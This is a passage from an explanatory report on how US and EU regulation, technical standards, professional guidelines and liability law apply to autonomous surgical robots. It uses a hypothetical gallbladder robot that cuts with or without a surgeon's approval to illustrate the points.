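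For the gallbladder robot, a plan could allow retraining on recordings from new hospitals if the new version passed a fixed test on cases not used in its training. The plan could also limit how many operations the new version performed before someone reviewed the results. The guidance doesn't set the number of test cases, so the strength of the test depends on what the maker proposes and the FDA accepts.

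Removing the surgeon's approval shouldn't count as a planned update. A plan is for changes that keep the device within its intended use, and removing the approval would take away the check the original authorisation relied on. Even changing one number can matter. Lowering the confidence required for a cut needs no retraining, but it lets the robot cut when it is more likely to be wrong.

### The FDA's 2026 discussion paper

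On August 18, 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a paper on devices that use AI to generate open-ended outputs such as text. The FDA states that the paper is not guidance and changes no policy, and it leaves open whether it has the legal authority to adopt the ideas. It accepted comments until October 19.

The FDA's discussion paper includes a grid for judging risk on two axes. One axis is how independently the software acts, from giving neutral information, to directing someone to act, to acting under supervision, to acting alone. The other is the consequences of relying on an incorrect output, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), which reproduces the FDA's figure.

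That second axis, severity, runs from limited to severe. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the FDA rates software that autonomously prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat as less risky than software that autonomously starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Severity overlaps with irreversibility, but a designer needs to know both, because a check after the action can still help correct a misplaced clip, whereas it can't undo a cut.

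Innolitics lists ten areas of proposed testing. The one for systems that carry out multi-step tasks includes human checkpoints before irreversible actions, the same precaution as stopping before surgical scissors close. Another area treats false confidence as a safety failure. The FDA also counts excessive caution as an error, including needless refusals and needless referrals to emergency care.

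The paper would apply to a gallbladder robot only if the robot used generative AI. SRT-H's planner generates instructions in words, so a product built on it might qualify, but a network that only labels tissue probably would not.

*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the grid with the usual way of assessing device risk, by the probability and severity of harm. As software becomes more independent, people oversee it less, so an incorrect output is more likely to cause harm. The size of that increase depends on how many errors the overseer catches, which the grid doesn't take into account.

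Covington notes that the FDA hasn't explained how positions on the grid relate to Classes I to III, or how much evidence each would require. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency also asks whether systems that take several steps by themselves, with fewer chances for human review, need additional oversight.

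The most contested idea is to accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, strongly supports it, arguing that a study before release tests one version of the software at one moment and that monitoring finds failures nobody predicted. Lenz is sceptical that the FDA will follow through, because the agency has suggested similar trades before and been reluctant to make them.

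The trade-off is much less attractive for an irreversible cut, because injury monitoring detects a problem only after patients have been hurt. Running the system silently, without letting its outputs affect care, avoids this. The FDA calls this "shadow deployment" and includes it among the options for testing before release.

None of this is likely to become a rule soon. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the paper will inform future guidance. Covington says that after a similar FDA paper on AI in 2019, the main guidance documents took years to come out.

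### What European law adds

European device law uses irreversibility to classify software. The Medical Device Regulation has four classes, I, IIa, IIb and III. Under its Rule 11, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in Class IIa. It moves to Class IIb if the decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, and to Class III if they could cause death or "an irreversible deterioration of a person's state of health".

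The case for putting duct-labelling software in Class III seems stronger than the case for Class IIb, because many patients remain ill for life after a severed bile duct is repaired. A maker might still argue for Class IIb because surgeons can reconstruct the duct.

Rule 22 puts a treatment device in Class III if its built-in diagnostic function largely determines how the device manages the patient. Its examples are closed-loop systems and automated external defibrillators. A robot that identifies a duct and then cuts it fits the rule fairly well, although whether identifying normal anatomy counts as diagnosis is debatable.

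The regulation also requires makers of programmable devices to reduce the risks from a single fault as far as possible. Like the FDA's fallback modes, this requirement helps more when a camera breaks than when the system makes an error with high confidence.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems. AI in a medical device is high-risk if the device needs assessment by an outside body, as devices in Class IIa and above do. Article 9 requires a risk-management process throughout the system's life, including tests against metrics and probability thresholds set in advance. The maker chooses the thresholds, and the Act sets no maximum rate for errors such as wrong cuts.

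Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or override its output, and stop it in a safe state. The oversight measures must match the system's risks and autonomy. The Act does not require a person to approve each irreversible action. It requires two people to confirm a result only for certain uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd.

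Article 15 covers failures more directly, requiring high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through backup or fail-safe plans.

These duties don't yet apply to medical devices. A July 2026 amendment changed the start date to August 2, 2028 for AI in products covered by existing safety laws, including medical devices such as surgical robots, and to December 2, 2027 for uses the Act itself lists, including emergency patient triage. A surgical robot already on the market by August 2, 2028 would come under the duties only after a significant change in its design.

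In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a different part of the Act's list of product laws. If legislators agree, Articles 9 and 14 would no longer apply to devices directly, but the Commission could add similar duties through device law. A company designing a robot now should probably plan for effective oversight either way, because device law already requires the company to control the risks of use.

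**Data protection.** Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if the decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions for decisions that use health data are narrow, and generally require safeguards and either explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest.

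It is unclear whether a robot's choice of duct during an operation is a "decision" in this sense. If it is, a surgeon's approval exempts the robot from the rule only if the surgeon has real influence over the choice. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the EU's highest court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision when a lender relies heavily on it. A hospital whose surgeons approve every label without looking might face a similar argument. The right to contest a decision, one of the usual safeguards, does little for a patient whose duct has already been cut.

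### Technical standards

Regulators leave much of the engineering detail to technical standards. Manufacturers can usually show that a device meets the rules in other ways, but following a recognised standard is easier.

**ISO 14971** covers risk management for all medical devices. It defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, so irreversibility counts as part of severity. It also ranks the ways to reduce risk, with safer design first, then protective measures, then warnings and training.

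For the gallbladder robot, keeping the scissors off the arm until someone has confirmed the duct would be a safer design. An interlock that blocks the blades is a protective measure. A message telling the surgeon to check the anatomy is a warning, which ranks last of the three. A maker who relies on a warning alone should have to explain why the other two weren't possible.

**IEC 60601-1-10** applies to closed-loop devices. It requires makers to analyse what could disturb the control loop and to specify how the system will respond. The FDA bases much of its 2023 guidance on this standard, including its definition of a fallback mode.

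**IEC 80601-2-77** sets requirements for the basic safety and essential performance of robotically assisted surgical equipment. Essential performance means the functions whose loss would create an unacceptable risk. For a robot holding an artery shut, these should include keeping its grip during a power failure. For a robot that cuts a duct without human approval, they should include identifying the duct correctly.

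The technical report IEC TR 60601-4-1 gives guidance on autonomy. As *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* explains, it divides a task into four functions: generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result. This division is more precise than a single level of autonomy because it shows which functions the person still performs. Lee and colleagues criticise the report for concentrating on technical measures and neglecting how surgeons and robots work together.

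### One robot, with and without approval

A hypothetical robot finds the cystic duct, places its clips and moves open scissors around the duct. One version clips and cuts only after the surgeon approves each step. The other goes ahead once its confidence is high enough, while the surgeon watches with a stop button. Nobody has yet applied the rules to such a machine, so the classifications below are the most likely readings.

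| | Surgeon approves each clip and cut | Robot proceeds by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects the duct | Surgeon, from the robot's proposal | Robot |
| US class and route | Possibly Class II through De Novo | Probably Class III, with PMA |
| EU device class | Probably III, under Rule 11 | Probably III, under Rule 22 |
| AI Act, from August 2028 | High-risk; approval can provide the oversight | High-risk; a stop button may not be enough |
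| GDPR Article 22 | Probably doesn't apply if the surgeon really decides | May apply |
| If the camera fails | Stop, and withdraw the request for approval | Stop before the blades start to close |

A 510(k) clearance looks unlikely even for the version that asks for human input. Its maker would need a predicate device that raised the same safety questions, and Lee and colleagues' review includes no such robot. The De Novo pathway would let the FDA write special controls for tissue identification, perhaps starting from the AquaBeam rule. The agency could still decide that the risk is too high for Class II.

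Removing the approval step would probably affect the device's class more in the United States than in Europe, where both versions are likely to be in Class III already. In Europe, the change would instead make it harder to meet Article 14's requirement for human oversight, because a surgeon with a stop button can't react fast enough to oversee the cut itself. To comply, the maker might have to slow the final movement, add a pause before it or restore the approval step.

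Both regulatory systems apply easier requirements to a robot that asks a surgeon to approve its cuts, so the maker should have to show what the surgeon's review contributes. A test could include cases in which the robot proposes cutting the wrong duct and measure how many of those proposals surgeons reject. The FDA's closed-loop guidance and Article 14 of the EU AI Act both mention automation bias, but neither sets a minimum rejection rate. A robot could therefore qualify for the easier route even if surgeons approved most of its wrong cuts.

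## What professional guidelines and liability law say

A patient whose main bile duct was severed after a surgeon approved the robot's choice could sue the surgeon, the hospital or the manufacturer. No court appears to have decided such a case. Professional bodies have published views on who should control surgical AI and who should pay for its mistakes. Their guidance is voluntary, as KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* (2026) points out, but a lawyer could cite it as evidence of what a careful surgeon or hospital would have done.

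### What surgeons' and doctors' organisations want

SAGES, the surgical society that ran the critical-view competition, has two white papers from 2025. In the September draft on regulation, Guzman and colleagues argue that surgical AI differs from diagnostic tools because it guides irreversible actions in real time, with no chance to cross-check a wrong recommendation. Their example is software that leads a surgeon to cut the bile duct. They are right about irreversibility, but their argument about time is weaker, because a robot with open scissors around a duct can usually wait. When there is no time for a check, it is often because the designer didn't allow for one.

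Their high-risk tier is also confusing. It covers technology that can start an irreversible action by itself, but its examples include MIRA and Versius, two robots that surgeons steer. A regulator who followed the examples would put today's remote-controlled robots in the same tier as a robot that chooses a duct and cuts it on its own.

*Risk and Liability in the Deployment of AI Systems for Surgery*, the November paper by Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues, calls for surgeons to earn certification for each AI tool, with training on how it fails and when to override it. It also calls for developers to build in limits on which patients a tool can be used for. Such limits might, for example, prevent a gallbladder robot tested only on mild inflammation from starting on a severe case.

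The American Medical Association (AMA) has gone further on human control, with a policy that a qualified human should be able to override AI in medical decisions "with few exceptions" (reprinted in Tyroch, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice*). "Qualified" means a licensed physician who could provide the same service without the AI. Fewer surgeons may meet that definition if robots take over the routine operations. Under the policy, the physician's judgment should also come earlier as the potential harm increases, which for a duct means before the clip is applied.

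In June 2026, AMA delegates voted to seek laws requiring autonomous tools to work at the direction of the treating physician (Henry, 2026, *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*). The AMA's October framework for AI that performs clinical functions leaves more room for autonomy. Its central principle is that clinical authority "should be earned through evidence", with oversight changing as the evidence does (quoted in Kallur, *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*). The two positions are compatible, since a physician can direct a tool without approving every action it takes.

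The strictest wording is in the World Medical Association's *WMA Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* (2025), which requires a physician to review all AI outputs before they affect care. Taken literally, this would stop an AI-controlled insulin pump from adjusting the dose overnight. The preamble is more flexible, allowing AI to perform "specific, well-defined tasks" independently under human accountability, but it doesn't specify whether cutting a duct is one of them.

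*Rapid AI Integration in Surgery Raises Safety and Governance Concerns* (Jacobs, 2026) calls for standards and clear accountability like those in aviation. The American College of Surgeons published this viewpoint in its *Bulletin* in June 2026, with a disclaimer that the opinions are the author's own. Jacobs also writes that robot-assisted surgery has reached level 4 autonomy, but that could be true only of experimental robots, because none of the robots cleared in the United States by the end of 2023 was above level 3.

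### Should a surgeon always stay in control?

The case for permanent control is strongest for unusual patients. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* argues that AI trained on past data will struggle with emergencies and outliers, and that surgeons generally understand the situation best. A surgeon might remember, for instance, that an earlier scan showed an abnormal duct. A surgeon's veto also can't cause the robot to make a wrong cut, and its only risk is needless stops, which do little harm if the surgeon is there to finish the operation.

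One objection to relying on a veto is that the surgeon may approve the robot's mistakes. The same review cites evidence that people and AI together perform worse on average than the better of the two alone, especially in decision-making. This evidence would justify removing the surgeon only if the robot were the better of the two, which nobody has shown in patients.

The case for letting a proven robot act alone is strongest where there is no surgeon. According to the review, the world falls short by about 143 million operations a year, and for many of the patients who miss out, the alternative to a robot may be no operation. With the earlier invented losses of 1,000 for a wrong cut and 20 for stopping, the robot had to be 98% sure before cutting. If the loss from stopping rises to 200 because nobody can take over, the threshold falls to 80%.

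However, a wrong cut is also worse without a surgeon, because nobody nearby can rebuild the duct. If the loss from a wrong cut rises to 5,000, the threshold goes back up to 96%. Hospitals in poorer regions contribute little training data, so the robot's confidence may be less reliable there. Many of these hospitals also couldn't afford the robot. The review warns that companies may test products in these regions to avoid stricter standards at home.

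A remote surgeon could approve the cut instead. Jacobs describes a London surgeon who operated on a patient in Gibraltar, more than 1,000 miles away, with negligible delay. But if the connection failed during an operation, the patient would again have no surgeon.

Speed justifies autonomy in an implanted defibrillator but matters less in gallbladder removal. Sudden bleeding is an exception, but the robot can respond first by pressing on the vessel, which is reversible. A designer could let the robot do that on its own and still require approval for every cut.

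In *Who Should Govern Surgical AI?*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Singer (2026) objects to giving either surgeons or regulators central control. Singer would let patients choose, with clear liability rules and open reporting of outcomes. This can't work well for a new robot, which has no outcomes to report yet.

Jones and Bramstedt want a surgeon in the loop only "for now", and the AMA's October framework lets a system's authority grow with evidence. The dispute depends on how low a robot's error rate would have to be before the robot could cut without approval, and neither source specifies a threshold.

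### If the surgeon approved the cut

Suppose inflammation has pulled the common bile duct into line with the gallbladder. The robot mislabels it as the cystic duct and asks the surgeon for approval to cut. The surgeon approves, the robot cuts, and the patient returns with jaundice a few days later.

The patient could sue the surgeon for negligence, but would have to show that the surgeon fell short of the standard of care, meaning the skill of a reasonably competent surgeon in similar circumstances, and that this caused the injury. Hashimoto and colleagues note that courts have held doctors liable for relying on faulty guidelines or diagnostic software, because doctors have to verify critical information themselves. If the video shows that fat still covered the hepatocystic triangle, the robot's 99% confidence would be a poor defence. The surgeon would have a stronger defence if all three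 safety conditions appeared to be met and most surgeons would have made the same mistake.

Rejecting the robot's advice may not protect the surgeon either. Hashimoto and colleagues cite a public survey suggesting that doctors who refuse an AI's advice to depart from standard care are no safer from blame if the patient is harmed. On November 9, 2026, the AMA adopted a policy of seeking legal protection for doctors who decline to follow AI, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. The policy, which sets lobbying goals and doesn't change the law, also calls for vendors, manufacturers or distributors to be liable when a defective AI product harms a patient.

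A patient suing the manufacturer would usually rely on product liability. Legal 500's *Products Liability In Robotics* (2026) explains that this liability is often strict, so the patient doesn't have to prove carelessness. The patient still has to show that a defect or an inadequate warning caused the injury. A lawyer could argue that the training data contained too little abnormal anatomy, or that the manufacturer never warned surgeons about levels of inflammation at which the system hadn't been tested.

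The manufacturer would probably respond that the surgeon was there to catch the error. The patient's lawyer could then ask how many wrong cuts surgeons had approved in the company's own tests. A company that never measured this would struggle to argue that the surgeon's approval was an effective safeguard.

The hospital could be negligent if it failed to vet the robot, install updates or withdraw it when it performed badly. Disclaimers and indemnity clauses in the hospital's contract with the manufacturer may also determine who ultimately pays. Hashimoto and colleagues illustrate shared responsibility with a bile duct injury that results from five failures: two by the developer, two by the hospital and one by the surgeon.

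### If the robot cut without asking

Suppose the robot makes the same cut as soon as its confidence is high enough, while the surgeon watches with a stop button. The blades close too quickly for the surgeon to stop them, so it would be hard to call the surgeon negligent for not intervening. The surgeon could still be liable for choosing the robot for an unsuitable patient, ignoring earlier signs of trouble during dissection, or failing to respond to bile in the field after the cut.

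The claim against the manufacturer becomes more important because its software made the decision. Under the American Medical Association (AMA) policy reprinted by Tyroch, developers of autonomous clinical AI "must accept this liability" for system failures and misdiagnoses, and should carry insurance for it. In diagnosis, the company behind the autonomous retinal screening test already accepts liability for its system's errors, according to the AMA's *Why health care AI can't replace medicine's human component*. Its risk is easier to insure, though, because the next screening may still catch a missed eye disease.

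Strict liability would not make the manufacturer pay for every injury. Suppose the robot severs the main duct in 1 of every 1,000 operations and surgeons do so in 3. The company could argue that a robot safer than surgeons isn't defective. The patient could answer that requiring a cholangiogram before the cut would have prevented this injury at little cost. The patient's argument seems stronger, because a low average error rate doesn't excuse leaving out a cheap and effective check.

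Such claims are about to become easier to bring in the EU. Its revised Product Liability Directive expressly extends strict liability to software and AI, and member states have until December 9, 2026 to write it into national law. A company could then no longer avoid strict liability by arguing that the faulty duct label came from software rather than the machine. The patient would still have to show that the label led to the injury, which could be difficult without the robot's records.

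If two companies built the robot, they may also blame each other. Guzman and colleagues warn that current rules leave responsibility unclear when a device manufacturer works with a separate software developer.

### What courts have decided

The closest surgical litigation involves TruDi, the navigation system in the injury reports described earlier. On September 21, 2026, a Texas appeals court rejected a petition from its maker, Acclarent, over redacted parts of documents in one lawsuit, according to the Arabic newspaper article *عندما يصل الذكاء الاصطناعي الطبي إلى المحكمة... من يتحمل مسؤولية الخطأ؟* in Asharq Al-Awsat. The ruling concerned access to evidence and did not find that the device had injured anyone. Such documents can matter because they may reveal what a company knew about its system and how the company tested it.

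In August 2025, a Miami jury returned a $329 million verdict against Tesla, including $200 million in punitive damages, over a fatal crash in which its Autopilot system allegedly malfunctioned. Drivers are supposed to supervise Autopilot, so having a human supervisor doesn't necessarily protect a manufacturer from liability. But one jury's verdict about a car doesn't determine how a court would treat a surgical robot.

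*Auditable medical AI in surgery* (2026) argues that investigators will need to establish what a system based its output on, and when. For the severed duct, they would need the images the robot used, the software version, and the log of the robot's and the surgeon's answers.

### Blame without control

Hashimoto and colleagues report that surgeons in interview studies generally accept final responsibility as "captain of the ship". That made sense when the surgeon held the scissors, but a surgeon who only watches a robot make the cut may be blamed for something they could not have prevented. Singer proposes that "liability should follow control, not tradition", and expects courts to blame the surgeon by default unless the rules change.

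The definition of negligence offers surgeons some protection. In the experiment with bowel surgery videos, only about one surgeon in 20 recognised a ureter injury as it happened. If 19 out of 20 surgeons would miss an error, missing it doesn't fall below the standard of a reasonably competent surgeon. But a jury would watch the video already knowing which tube was the main duct, so the error could look obvious.

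Professional bodies disagree on how far to protect the supervisor. Jones and Bramstedt leave ultimate accountability with the surgeon. The World Medical Association wants liability to reflect each party's role, but also says final responsibility for treatment must always lie with the physician. A hospital could use that second statement to shift blame onto a surgeon who had no time to react.

Surgeons should arguably keep some liability, because someone who can't be blamed for approving a wrong cut has less reason to examine the duct carefully. But if the surgeon carries all of it, the manufacturer has less reason to improve the robot or the confirmation screen. It would be fairer to hold surgeons responsible for errors they had a real chance to catch. According to Asharq Al-Awsat, that chance requires understanding the tool's limits and having the time and authority to reject its advice.

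### What to tell the patient

In one of Jones and Bramstedt's fictional cases, a robot misses a treatable cancer next to the area it is operating on. The patient, who was never told that the operation would involve AI, learns of the cancer six months later. Jones and Bramstedt want surgeons to discuss the robot's abilities and limits with patients before surgery and include them on the consent form.

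Jacobs adds that patients must understand who or what is operating, and who is accountable if something goes wrong. For a gallbladder robot, the surgeon should explain:

- which steps the robot performs, and whether the surgeon approves each cut or only watches
- how many patients it has operated on, and what that says about its error rate
- what training the surgeon has had with this robot
- what the alternatives are, including an operation without it
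- who would be responsible for an injury, as far as the law is clear

The patient should also know what the robot does when its sensing is uncertain. The surgeon could say that the robot will stop before cutting, and that the surgeon will then look again, X-ray the ducts or finish the operation by hand. If the anatomy stays unclear, the surgeon may switch to a bail-out procedure, which has its own risks. If no surgeon will be in the room, the patient needs to know who would take over and how soon.

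It is just as important to explain that the robot can make a mistake even when its measured uncertainty is low. A patient told only that "it stops when in doubt" could reasonably conclude that it will always stop before cutting the wrong duct. The surgeon should therefore describe any independent check before the cut, or say that there is none.

Some surgeons may not understand an autonomous system well enough to explain its risks to patients. The Hamlyn Symposium's *The role and risks of AI in the future of surgical robotics* asks whether consent is informed if surgeons can't explain a system's uncertainty and failure modes. The World Medical Association suggests that, when full technical understanding is impractical, patients may rely on their doctors, hospitals and regulators to protect them. That is reasonable for the details of a neural network, but surgeons should still explain when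 the robot will stop, because patients can understand that without knowing how the software works.

The World Medical Association supports patients' right to decline AI-mediated treatment where feasible. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* recommends asking patients separately for consent to the use of AI in the operation and to the reuse of their data. A patient could then agree to robotic surgery but refuse to let the robot's maker train on the video. Congdon (2026), in *AI in the OR*, quotes a spinal surgeon who shows patients examples of robotic surgery and discusses its risks with them before they decide.

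This conversation has to take place well before some devices act. Someone in cardiac arrest can't consent to a shock, but a patient receiving an implanted defibrillator can learn in advance that it may deliver a painful shock without asking, and that it may delay the shock in case the abnormal rhythm stops by itself.

A patient's signature on a consent form doesn't excuse a careless surgeon or a defective robot. Hashimoto and colleagues explain that an unavoidable risk doesn't automatically create liability if the surgeon disclosed it properly, but failing to take reasonable steps to reduce it could still be negligent. They also propose that a surgeon who doesn't disclose that an AI tool is uncertified could breach informed consent, even if the surgeon operates competently.
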